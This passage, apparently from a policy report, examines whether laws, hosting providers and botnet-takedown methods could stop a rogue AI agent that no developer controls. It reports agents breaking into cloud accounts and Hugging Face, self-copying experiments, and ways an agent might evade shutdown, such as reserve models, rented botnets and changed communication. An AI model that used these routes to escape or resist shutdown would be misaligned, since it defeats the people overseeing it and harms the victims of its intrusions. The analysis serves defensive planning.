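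California's legislature had already faced this problem in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and all derivatives "controlled by the developer". Without that limit, a company that released its weights would have been responsible for shutting down versions it had never seen on machines it could not reach. The limit made the duty possible to meet but left those versions uncovered.

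SB 1047 would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models. This applied only to customers with enough computing power to train a very large model, so it would not have covered an agent renting one GPU for a dollar or two an hour. Still, the invented case includes a company of this kind, and none of the three federal bills places a shutdown duty on companies that rent out servers.

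Perez's survey suggests why that omission matters. It lists six places where people could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips inside them and the power supply. No AI law in the survey covers the server running the agent's program, the chips or the power supply. The developer of a closed model can at least stop the model. An agent with its own copy of the weights may run both the model and its program on one rented server, which would make that server the obvious place to stop it.

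New legal powers would not solve everything, though, because officials can have the power to order a shutdown that nobody is able to carry out. Perez also examined 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI. In 632 of them, nobody stopped the system because a necessary legal power or technical means was missing, and in 506 of those it was the legal power. But of the 35 such cases involving systems that act on their own, 30 lacked the technical means. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so this is weak evidence about rogue agents.

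### Plans that assume somebody will answer the phone

The incident-response part of the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, depends less on developers than any of the bills do. It recommended that NIST and CAISI help build AI into the standards and equipment that response teams use, and that CISA revise its playbooks for federal agencies so that security chiefs consult CAISI and other AI officials. It also called for agencies to encourage information sharing about AI vulnerabilities. Officials could do nearly all of this without a developer. But this part of the plan was mainly about failures in AI systems that important services rely on, and a CISA playbook for federal agencies would not bring CAISI into the response when a private business is robbed.

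CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) covers voluntary information sharing between the government and companies that develop, supply or use AI. Hosting providers could take part as well as developers. The playbook focuses on weaknesses and incidents in the AI systems that these companies build or use. A business attacked by somebody else's agent would more naturally report an ordinary break-in, because the agent is not a system it builds or uses.

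*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, is a more specific plan. It makes twelve main recommendations about detecting, escalating and containing such incidents, and eight of them name developers among those who should act. The table sorts all twelve by whether they would still help against an agent that no developer controls.

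| Would it still work? | Detection | Escalation | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, governments could lead it | Agree on a definition and warning signs; share information and track computing resources | None | None |
| Yes, if others did the developer's part | Build better tests | Require incident reports; coordinate between sectors and countries | Research containment methods |
| No, or too late to help | None | Developers' escalation procedures and drills; protection for developers' whistleblowers | Developers' containment measures; safety and alignment work; security for model weights; better safety culture and design |

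Two recommendations still work largely as written, four work if someone else takes the developer's place, and six do not work. This sorting is a matter of judgement. For example, a publisher's safety work before release might make a rogue agent less likely, but whoever makes a derivative can undo it. Even a more generous count would show that the detection steps depend less on a developer than the containment steps do. All three detection steps still work in some form, while the only containment step that does is to do more research on containment.

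Somani and colleagues warn that open models are hard to monitor because people can use and modify them with little oversight. They found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Their containment advice still begins with developers preparing fast, flexible measures. Wasil and colleagues' 2024 plan also started with the developer.

### Is it reasonable to start with developers?

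There are good reasons for laws and plans to rely on developers. The most capable models are closed, and closed models caused the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026. Their developers can be identified and have offices and money, so a court can enforce an order against them. A developer can also stop every copy of an agent at once, which no hosting provider can do. If an agent on a closed model started causing serious harm, a working kill switch could save lives, so it is worth having even though it wouldn't work on agents built on open-weight models.

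Extending the same duties to publishers of open weights could easily do more harm than good. A publisher would have to either promise a shutdown it couldn't carry out or stop releasing its models, and copies already released would remain. If publishers stopped, defenders would also lose new models they could use, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack with an open-weight model.

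This defence depends on closed models staying ahead, but open models trail the best closed ones by only months. In August, CNBC reported that American officials and AI companies were debating whether to restrict Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 because they were catching up so fast. Palisade's copying experiments roughly measure the lag, though only for one narrow skill. The open Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, did better than Claude Opus 4, a leading closed model of 2025, but much worse than the newer Opus 4.6.

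Lawmaking is slow by comparison. The Kill Switch Act allows 90 days for its first rules, and the other two bills allow 180. Even if Congress passed all three in December 2026, some rules would not arrive until summer 2027. By then, open models could plausibly do much of what the closed models of summer 2026 did.

An incident that starts with a closed model could also spread to open-weight models, which no developer can shut down. In Palisade's experiments, Claude agents installed copies of open-weight models, and a DHS order to Anthropic would not reach copies like those.

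So the bills are worth passing for the agents they cover, and they could also give people more time to prepare for open-weight agents. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability first, software companies can fix flaws and officials can practise their response before open models catch up. That only helps if they use the time, and none of the three bills requires officials to plan for an agent that no developer controls.

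### The bills in the invented case

Suppose Congress had passed all three bills before the agent started. The Chinese company might have reported that its model was good at hacking, which would have given American officials some warning. Once the FBI told the company about the agent, the company might have had 72 hours to report the loss of control to the US government. The derivative's author might have owed a report too, but nobody knows who that is. DHS could decide that a covered incident had occurred but might have no company to send an order to. If the Chinese company's paid service were large enough to qualify, DHS could order it to close, but the agent doesn't use that service. An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary could cover the modified model by name without binding anyone running it. The two US hosting providers could switch off the agent's servers, but none of the three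 bills would require them to.

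## What can hosting providers do, and what can they be made to do?

A hosting provider can stop a server within minutes without anyone's permission. But it first has to notice the agent or believe a report about it, and US law doesn't require it to look for one. If the provider refuses to act, officials usually need a court order, and an American court has little power over a company with no presence in the United States.

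### The companies an agent may depend on

| Kind of company | What it can cut off | Time needed once it decides | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | All servers and files in an account | Minutes | Copies at other companies |
| Small renter of GPUs | The rented servers | Minutes if somebody is on duty | Copies at other companies |
| Peer-to-peer computing market | The rental, if a company runs the market | Minutes to days | Machines rented elsewhere |
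| Seller of access to open models | The model, for agents without their own copy | Minutes | Its software, accounts and notes |
| Model repository | New downloads | Minutes | Every existing copy of the weights |
| Domain registrar | A web address | Hours, or a day or two while old records expire | Servers it can reach by numerical address |
| Payment service | New payments | Seconds for a card, never for some cryptocurrencies | Servers it has already paid for |

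The times are rough estimates for the technical step alone, and the decision usually takes longer. A large cloud provider like Amazon has security staff working around the clock, while a company with a few hundred GPUs may have one person who reads complaints on weekdays. On peer-to-peer markets, people rent out their own machines, sometimes through software that no single company runs, so responders might have to contact each machine's owner separately.

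An agent that buys access to an open model is much easier to stop than one with its own copy, because the seller can close the account and may have logs of everything the agent asked. A capable agent could prepare for losing access by keeping a smaller model of its own in reserve.

Payment services can limit how many servers an agent rents, though they can't stop a server that is already running. At $50 a day for a GPU server, $10,000 of stolen money would pay for 20 servers for ten days. An agent that has to keep stealing to pay for servers keeps creating victims who might report it.

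### What a hosting provider can see

Hosting providers know a lot about how much computing their customers use but little about what they use it for. Billing records show the customer's name and card, and whether other accounts share that card. A bank's complaint about a stolen card is a good warning sign, but it can arrive weeks after the server started.

The provider can also see how much traffic a server sends and where it goes, though encryption usually hides the contents. A server that tries to connect to thousands of unfamiliar machines stands out. The alert that OpenAI received on 27 June came from a port sweep, which tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Staff still let the test continue, which shows that people can make the wrong decision even after a good alert.

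Hardware load is less helpful, because a GPU running a rogue agent looks much the same from outside as one running a company's customer-service chatbot or a student's project. Complaints from victims are probably the best evidence a provider gets, because they can include times, addresses and the commands the intruder ran, but they only come after a break-in.

A provider can often look inside a customer's server because it controls the physical machine and can copy the disk and memory. Contracts and privacy laws limit when it may do this, and customers would leave if it did so without good reason. Some providers sell "confidential computing", in which the chip encrypts a customer's data during processing so that even the provider can't read it.

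*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various controls on AI computing are. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development of the most advanced AI. It gives a high rating to monitoring or restricting AI at the data-centre level, for example with switches that disable chips or outside measurements that classify what the chips are doing. It gives a low rating to both monitoring through software and monitoring consumer computers, meaning that not even working prototypes exist.

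The high rating is less encouraging than it sounds for stopping a rogue agent. A government trying to halt AI development mostly needs to know whether a data centre is training a large model, but responders have to find one customer among thousands who are all running finished models. A switch that disables a whole building would stop all of those customers.

Automatic detection is also hard when rogue agents are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to rogue agents, and a detector that catches 99% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent customers along with the ten agents. The provider would then have to check every flagged account by some other means or shut down about a thousand innocent customers for each agent.

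### Could a provider spot the weights?

Publishers often release weights with 16 bits for each parameter, but people can compress them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. Four bits is half a byte, so the compressed model's size in gigabytes is half its number of parameters in billions. Real files are somewhat larger because some parts don't compress well.

| Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Transfer at 1 gigabit a second | Hardware needed to hold the weights |
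|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 32 seconds | An ordinary gaming computer |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | Just under 2 minutes | One high-end gaming GPU |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | About 27 minutes | Three 80 GB data-centre GPUs |
| 700 billion | 350 GB | About 47 minutes | Five 80 GB data-centre GPUs |

Hosting providers can't reliably detect an agent copying itself by transfer size alone. An 8-billion-parameter model can take up about 4 GB, less than many video games, so flagging every transfer of that size would produce too many false alarms. Even a 200 GB transfer could be a backup or a film studio's footage. Large incoming transfers are especially common because customers constantly download public models. An agent can also download a public model onto each new server instead of sending its own copy, as some of Palisade's agents did in their copying experiments.

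Hosting providers can do more about agents that run on large models, because those models need servers with several data-centre GPUs. Few companies rent out such servers, and they cost enough that a provider might reasonably check who is paying. A 27-billion-parameter model can run on a GPU in someone's home, with no hosting provider involved.

A repository can search for weights more effectively by computing a digital fingerprint of each file it stores. If responders found an unusual derivative on a seized server, they could send its fingerprint to the repository, which could remove the matching file and check which accounts and internet addresses had downloaded it. Some of those addresses might belong to the agent's other servers. This would fail if the agent copied the weights directly between its own machines, or if retraining or compressing the model again had changed the fingerprint.

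### Modal Labs in July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face operated from a server at Modal Labs, a New York company that runs other companies' code. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that let anyone compile and run code without a password. Modal says it never allows this by default and gives customers the means to restrict access to such applications.

OpenAI's timeline shows agents running commands in the customer's container, an isolated area for one customer's software, at 08:30 UTC on 9 July. That evening, two of them set up a lasting connection that gave them full control of the container. They used the container to relay traffic and to query outside services with stolen login details. On 12 July they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file to it, and that night they connected it to Hugging Face's internal network. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is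 only about five and a half times as large as that file.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers. Modal's statement does not mention any alert from Modal's own systems, and the companies' accounts do not make clear who closed the customer's application or when. Reuters made Modal's role public on 28 July.

Modal would have struggled to notice the agents, because the application existed to run strangers' code and the agents' commands probably looked like normal use. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told reporters that the platform had not been compromised. That seems to be true, and no other Modal customer was affected. But the isolation that protects Modal's customers from each other doesn't protect the rest of the internet from a customer's container.

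Outsiders also had trouble finding out whose application it was, although Modal had an account it could contact. The application ran a version of CyberGym, a hacking test developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Jingxuan He, one of the test's creators, did not know who had set up this copy, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

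If Modal had closed the container on 9 July, the attack would have slowed but might not have ended. The agents were running at OpenAI, which did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July. Many of their runs had already ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The agents also had other places to work from. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that they got into four accounts at four services, using one as a relay and another for storage. Hugging Face's timeline describes agents that switched channels when defenders blocked them and rebuilt their tools whenever they started afresh (quoted in skybrian, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*).

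A provider could do more against an agent that runs its own copy of the model on a rented server, because stopping the server would stop that copy as well as its connection. Responders therefore need to find out early whether a suspicious server runs the model or only relays its traffic.

### Acting without an order

Most hosting contracts let the provider suspend a customer who breaks the law, attacks others or endangers the service. In January 2021, Amazon suspended the social network Parler over violent posts, about a day after warning it. Parler sued, and a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, partly because the contract appeared to allow the suspension. Suspending an agent that breaks into businesses would be much easier to justify.

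The network companies that connect a hosting provider to the internet can act too. In November 2008, two of them disconnected McColo, a California host whose customers ran much of the world's spam. They acted on evidence from a journalist and didn't need a court order. Global spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight. But McColo briefly got back online through another network, and criminals used the time to move part of their operation to Russia. Within about four months, spam was close to its old level. A rogue agent could use a similar gap to move its copies if the companies cutting it off don't coordinate.

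Stolen accounts are easier to act on in one respect, because the provider can call the real owner, who will usually want the servers stopped and can agree to let officials see the files. If someone opened the account under a false name, the provider has no real owner to ask. It can still stop the server, but it generally needs legal process or a specific exception before it can give the contents to the FBI.

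### What officials can demand

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law, governs most demands for a hosting provider's data. Other laws allow officials to take property or stop certain crimes:

| Legal tool | Needs a judge beforehand? | What officials get | Does it stop the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | No | The provider keeps existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90 | No |
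| Subpoena | No | The customer's name, address, connection times and payment details | No |
| Court order for records | Yes | More detailed records, but not the contents of files | No |
| Search warrant | Yes | Files, possibly including the weights and the agent's notes | Not by itself |
| Seizure warrant | Yes | A server, domain name or money | Yes, if they take or disable the server |
| Injunction | Yes | An order against further harm, which may require companies to help | Yes, for whatever it covers |

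Officials can email a preservation request within minutes of learning about a server, and they should, because the provider might otherwise delete the evidence when it closes the account. But the request covers only records that already exist and doesn't stop the agent from changing its files afterwards, so copying the disk quickly is safer.

A judge can approve an urgent warrant by telephone, and one court can often authorise searches of data held by providers in several states. During an ongoing attack, senior Justice Department officials can approve collecting traffic records (who is connecting to whom) and then apply to a judge within 48 hours. These records could help investigators trace an agent's other servers while it is still running.

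An injunction normally needs a defendant, but courts allow cases against unknown people, so prosecutors could sue whoever started the agent even if they don't know who that is. The government can seek such injunctions mainly to stop fraud and illegal interception of communications. The fraud law probably covers an agent that uses stolen cards, but it might not cover one that breaks into systems without stealing anything.

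None of these tools was designed for software that nobody directs, but most depend on evidence that a crime happened, or that a server contains evidence of one, rather than on knowing who committed it. A judge might question whether an abandoned program can commit a crime, but the unknown person who started it could still be a suspect.

### Can an official order a shutdown without a court?

In ordinary circumstances, hosting providers apparently can't be made to act against a rogue agent. The FBI can ask, and a provider will often agree, but it can refuse. CISA can give orders only about federal systems, so a cloud company might have to act on a government server but could ignore CISA's advice to do the same for a private customer.

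The US Treasury can sanction foreign hackers, after which American companies must stop serving them. But sanctions apply only to people, organisations and their property. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction parts of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, because they were programs that nobody could own or alter. An abandoned agent could raise a similar problem, although somebody owns the servers it runs on.

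The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or close wire communication facilities after proclaiming war or a threat of war. No court has decided whether that includes cloud servers, and using a wartime power against a few rented machines would be far out of proportion. The power might matter in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, where people had died and agents were spreading worldwide.

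The Commerce Department improvised when it used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and officials might try something similar with a hosting provider. The provider could challenge such an order, but it would probably comply while the case was pending.

### Customer identification

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would require providers to verify these customers' identities, keep details such as their means of payment and their physical, email and IP addresses, and make foreign resellers do the same. It would also let Commerce restrict accounts from particular countries, or those of particular foreigners, if it found that the account holders were using American servers for malicious hacking.

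The Commerce Department has apparently never issued a final rule, so providers have no general duty to check. The proposed rule would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained very powerful AI models, but that requirement relied on President Biden's 2023 AI order, which is no longer in force.

A finished rule would help investigators only modestly with a rogue agent. It might stop an unknown foreigner from renting the first server under an obviously false name. For an American customer, it would only require the provider to establish that the customer was American. It would not stop an agent using a real company's stolen account, since that company would already have passed the check. Commerce's power to restrict accounts is closer to what responders need, but it was designed for use against foreign hackers and would require an investigation first.

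A more promising idea in the proposal is to exempt providers from the identity checks if they run an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. This would reward them for monitoring how customers behave, which remains useful when an AI agent is using an account in a real person's name.

### Protection for sharing warnings

A provider that finds an agent's server could help others by sharing the agent's internet addresses, file fingerprints and methods. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share such information under its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal details. It also protects them when they monitor their own systems for threats.

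Congress let the law expire at the end of September 2025 and has since revived it for short periods, one of which ended on 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has extended it again, the protection has lapsed. Companies can still share warnings without it, but their lawyers will want to review more of them first, and an agent could easily spread during a day's review. Even when in force, the law doesn't protect a provider that shuts down the wrong customer. The provider relies mainly on its contract for that protection.

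### Foreign hosts and slow requests

An American warrant can require a US company to hand over data from its servers abroad, but it can't compel a foreign company with no presence in the United States. Formal requests between governments are slow. In 2013, a presidential review group found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests from other countries.

Police have faster channels for preserving and obtaining data, though getting data doesn't in itself shut down the server. About 80 countries, not including China and Russia, belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and each has a contact point, available at all hours, that can help preserve evidence. Since August 2026, authorities in one European Union country have also been able to require a provider in another to hand over data within eight hours in an emergency. American investigators can't issue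 those orders, but European police could if there were victims in their own country.

Palisade's agent took about 54 minutes for each step of its chain across four countries. At that pace, an agent that never failed could take eight or nine more steps while a host took an eight-hour working day to answer one request. Real agents would fail often, but responders would still do better to contact every known host at once than to wait for the first one to answer.

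Some hosts, known as bulletproof hosts, advertise that they ignore complaints, but governments can still put pressure on them. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that had served ransomware gangs, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline. The police could act against a Russian company because these servers were in the Netherlands. If the machines are in a less cooperative country, network companies elsewhere can block traffic to them. The agent would keep running but would find it harder to reach new victims.

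### Shutting down the wrong customer

A provider acting quickly will sometimes make mistakes, and courts don't always prevent them. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a federal judge to give it control of 22 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals used to control hijacked computers. No-IP had no chance to object beforehand. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its systems could not handle the traffic, and No-IP said millions of innocent users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

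Hardware seizures can do similar damage. In 2011, FBI agents investigating one customer took servers from a data centre in Virginia, and several unrelated websites went down.

Providers can reduce the harm to customers by pausing a suspicious virtual server instead of deleting it. A paused server keeps its disk, and usually its memory, so the provider can restore it if the suspicion is wrong. Pausing also preserves the agent's instructions and notes. Pausing is still a serious step if the customer is a hospital, and the real owner of a stolen account may have legitimate systems running beside the agent's. If the provider can tell which servers are suspicious, it should pause only those.

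### Should providers have stronger duties?

Hosting providers have little financial reason to look for rogue agents. An agent that rents GPUs around the clock brings in steady revenue until a payment fails. If a provider ignores the problem, the agent's victims bear most of the harm, which is the usual argument for regulation.

Cloud companies have objected that identity checks cost money, drive honest customers to foreign competitors and do little against criminals with stolen identities. The last objection is particularly strong for an agent that breaks into accounts. Small companies would also find it hard to run a security desk day and night, although they could share one or pay a larger company to run it for them.

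Civil-liberties objections concern monitoring customers more than identifying them. Identification does affect journalists, dissidents and people hiding from violent partners, who have good reasons to rent servers without giving their names to a government. But a duty to inspect customers' programs would expose medical records, trade secrets and private messages to find a very small number of rogue agents. Courts might also reject such a duty, because if the government requires a company to search its customers' files, judges may treat the company as an agent of the government, and the search may then need a warrant.

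US law on images of child sexual abuse imposes a narrower duty: providers must report images they know about, but the law expressly does not require them to search for them. A similar rule for rogue agents would avoid most of the privacy problem. But a provider could avoid the duty by not looking, and an agent is harder to recognise than an illegal image.

Barnett and colleagues warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release will require much more invasive measures and may not work at all. They argue that targeted oversight of AI work and its key inputs before release could minimize later government intrusion. For models already in circulation, their warning is a reason to be careful about what governments demand of hosts. A requirement to inspect every GPU customer would be extremely intrusive and would still miss home computers and foreign servers.

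Requiring providers to respond to reports of attacks is much easier to justify than requiring them to search for attacks themselves. A provider that receives specific evidence of an attack from a victim or the FBI could reasonably be required to examine it within hours, preserve the server's contents, and pause the server if the evidence holds up. This would cost providers little when no reports came in, and they would not have to read anyone's files without cause. Customers would need prompt notice and a quick way to appeal, because a business could easily use false reports to knock a competitor offline. A judge could review any shutdown the customer disputed.

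Such a duty could have helped once Hugging Face traced the agents to Modal's customer, because it would have required Modal to answer promptly. It would not have made Modal notice the agents in July.

### The hosts in the invented case

In the invented case, the business that first notices the agent could trace its traffic to the first US host and send a complaint. If the complaint included good logs, the host could pause the server the same day under its own terms of service, without waiting for the FBI. The FBI could meanwhile send preservation requests to both US hosts and get a warrant for the disk. The disk might show which accounts the agent was using at the second host, and their owners could agree to have those servers stopped. The repository could remove the derivative and check who had downloaded it. The foreign host would be harder to deal with. If it cooperated, its servers could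 be off within hours, but if it didn't, the FBI would have to work through foreign police while the agent used that host to rent or break into new machines. Executive Order 13984 would not have helped much even with a final rule, because most of the agent's accounts belong to real businesses. Even if all three hosts did everything they could, the hijacked routers and cameras in people's homes would still hold the passwords and scripts for a restart, and hosting providers can't switch those devices off.

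## Can the authorities remove an agent from hijacked machines?

US authorities could probably clean most of the hijacked machines they can find in the United States, but would struggle to do so fast enough to stop an agent that was still spreading. Their fastest operations against ordinary malware switched it off through the malware's own command system. An agent may have no such system if each copy runs its own model. Clean-ups that relied on the machines' owners have taken years.

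### How a botnet takedown works

Criminals who run botnets don't cooperate with the authorities either, so botnet takedowns are the nearest precedent. In an ordinary botnet, each hijacked machine regularly contacts a command server, from which the operator sends it instructions. A full takedown has four steps:

1. Find the command servers. Researchers take the malware apart, or infect a machine of their own and watch which addresses it contacts.
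2. Seize or redirect them. Police take the servers, or a court orders the companies that manage the botnet's domain names to point them at a server run by responders. The infected machines then contact the responders, who can count them.
3. Send a removal instruction. If the malware accepts a command to stop or uninstall itself, the responders' server can send one.
4. Notify the owners. Responders pass lists of infected addresses to internet providers, which warn their customers to fix the weakness that let the malware in.

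Many operations skip the third step because sending commands to strangers' computers is legally risky and could damage the machines. The machines then stay infected but receive no orders, and anyone who regains control of the command system can use them again.

### What came back after past takedowns

| Botnet and date of action | Size | Legal basis | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Millions of computers | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Nearly a million machines still infected in 2015 |
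| Coreflood, April 2011 | More than 2 million computers | Seizure warrants and a civil injunction | No known return |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | More than 700,000 computers | Search and seizure warrants | New attacks by December 2023 |
| Volt Typhoon's routers, December 2023 | Hundreds of US routers | Warrants covering several districts | Growing again by November 2024 |
| Kimwolf and three others, March 2026 | More than 3 million devices | Seizure warrants | A version built to survive takedowns |

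Conficker was a worm that began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Infected machines generated 250 possible command addresses a day, so seizing one address would not cut off the creators' control. Microsoft, other companies and academics formed a volunteer group that registered or blocked the addresses in advance. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 a day, and the group persuaded registries around the world to help block those too. This largely kept the creators from using the botnet, but the group sent no removal instruction and left owners to clean their own machines. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected, although the creators had abandoned the worm. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

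The FBI was much faster against Coreflood, which stole banking passwords. A federal judge in Connecticut let the government seize five command servers and 29 domain names and run a replacement server, which sent a stop command to the malware on American machines. The command worked only until a machine restarted, so the server had to keep resending it. The number of American machines contacting the server each day fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in nine days. The FBI uninstalled the malware only for owners who agreed in writing.

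The FBI removed the Qakbot malware from infected computers without waiting for their owners to agree. It redirected the computers to its own servers, which made them download an uninstaller. But the operation included no arrests, and Microsoft spotted a new Qakbot campaign less than four months later.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, hid its traffic by sending it through hijacked home and office routers that no longer received security updates. The FBI deleted the malware from the routers and changed their settings to prevent reinfection. But restarting a router undid the new settings, and the security flaws remained. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding its network of hijacked routers using the same kinds of device.

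On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three similar botnets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, the four had infected more than 3 million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States. American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers but announced no clean-up of the infected devices.

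Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already found a replacement running on 3 February. Its developers had added one function in response to attempts to take down their servers in December 2025. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* explains that this version looks up its command server in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, which thousands of computers store. No company controls the entry, so a court has nobody to order to change it. If the lookup fails, the malware tries a server hidden by the anonymity network Tor. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in February that the operators had also begun using I2P, a similar network. In May, police arrested a Canadian accused of running Kimwolf, but it is unclear whether the same people made the new version.

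In late October 2026, Google and its partners took down XCPE, a botnet that was even harder to remove. It consisted of 1.3 million Android TV boxes that, by Google's account, the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had deliberately infected before selling them. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that if an owner removed the malware, it reinstalled itself from the box's built-in software at the next restart. Google therefore attacked the command system, using legal action to take down Videostrong's domains and servers. It also disrupted the command domains of Videostrong's criminal customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) estimates that this disruption will cut those customers off from at least 10 million more devices.

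Videostrong and the operators of Kimwolf both sold access to their devices, so an agent with stolen money could rent machines from criminals instead of hijacking its own. An ordinary takedown of the seller's botnet would then cut off the agent too, even if nobody knew it was a customer.

### One warrant for machines in many districts

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. Until December 2016, a magistrate judge could generally authorise searches only in the judge's own district. There are 94 districts, so cleaning infected computers across the country could have required a separate warrant for almost every one.

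A 2016 amendment lets one judge authorise remote access to computers outside the judge's district if someone has used technology to conceal where the computers are. The judge can also do this when investigators are looking into a crime of damaging computers and the damaged computers are in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a paper or electronic copy of the warrant.

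Senator Ron Wyden and civil-liberties groups opposed the change because one warrant could let the FBI enter thousands of innocent victims' computers, and the government's software might damage them. The Justice Department replied that the amendment changed which judge could hear a request, not how much evidence it needed. Both points are fair. A clean-up means the government enters innocent people's machines, but the alternative may be to leave a criminal or an agent in control of them.

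The rule allows investigators to search computers and to seize or copy information. It doesn't mention deletion, but judges have approved it. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to remove hackers' backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced a court-authorised removal of Gootloader from more than 100 servers. The malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, so the operation concentrated on the servers that spread it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, worked with internet providers to identify infected systems and help notify their owners.

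Investigators could probably use the rule against a rogue agent by treating the unknown person who started it as the suspect. The evidence of a crime would be weaker if that person never meant the agent to break into anything.

A US warrant doesn't give the FBI authority over machines abroad, which seriously limits clean-ups of household devices. XCPE's Android TV boxes were in more than 200 countries, according to Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026). Even if the FBI removed an agent from every hijacked machine in the United States, the agent could return from the many machines abroad.

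### When there is no command server to seize

Guan and colleagues' experimental worm ran on its victims' machines, so it didn't depend on an attacker's server. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a sufficiently distributed worm of this kind could keep operating after responders removed the original attacker or the first server. Each copy would have a goal and could choose its own targets, and responders would have no built-in uninstall command to send.

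Law enforcement has dealt with botnets that had no central server to seize. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners took over GameOver Zeus, a botnet of between 500,000 and a million computers that passed instructions to each other. Responders sent the computers false lists of which others to contact, until they contacted a government-approved server instead of each other. This worked because every infected computer used the same fixed method of communication. Copies of an agent would also need a way to communicate to work together, but they could change it once they detected interference.

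The Exchange operation is a closer match. The FBI had no central server to use, so it entered each email server separately through the hackers' backdoor and then deleted the backdoor. Responders could remove an agent the same way if they knew which machines it was on and how to get in. But they would have to repeat the work for every machine, and it would be hard to automate if the agent used different methods on different machines.

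An agent could also adapt faster than human criminals. Kimwolf's developers had a new version running about two months after the December takedown attempts. Within hours of losing several machines, an agent might try another way of hiding. But it might misunderstand what had happened and make a useless change, since today's models often make mistakes on long tasks.

Because an agent acts on what it reads, responders might be able to stop it by leaving a message where it looks for information, telling it that its task is finished or that it should delete itself. If they had the same weights, they could first test thousands of messages on a copy they controlled. This would be the closest thing to an uninstall command, but there is no public record of anyone using it to clear an agent from hijacked machines. A message that stopped one copy might have no effect on another with different notes,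 or might alert it that someone was trying to remove it.

Even if responders removed the agent from a router, any surviving copy could reinfect it through the same flaw. To prevent that, they would have to fix the flaw, disconnect the router or persuade its owner to replace it.

### What makes an agent easier to find

华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic suggested internet providers look for household devices that suddenly transfer gigabytes of data. Uploads would be better evidence of an agent than downloads, since streaming a film is also a large download. But a device that criminals rent out as a relay would also upload a lot of data.

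Splitting a model among small devices also makes it fragile. In Anthropic's TV-box test, each of the 15 boxes handled two layers of the model. A model can't produce an answer with layers missing, so losing one box could stop the whole group unless a spare held the same layers. If responders cleaned 10% of devices at random, about 79% of 15-box groups would lose at least one box (1 − 0.9^15) and stop until they found replacements. 华尔街见闻's article claims that unplugging any one box would not affect the network, which may be true of a network with millions of boxes as a whole.

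If many of the hijacked devices relied on a model running elsewhere, as in the Toronto experiment, responders who found the few machines running the model could disable many other devices without visiting each one. These machines would be easier to spot than a hijacked router, because running a model keeps a GPU busy and the weaker devices have to contact them constantly.

Ordinary security measures can slow the agent too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists dividing networks into separate sections, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and fixing security flaws. Responders can do all of these without understanding the model. 华尔街见闻 also mentions a British law against selling connected devices with weak default passwords, which makes new devices harder to hijack but doesn't protect older ones.

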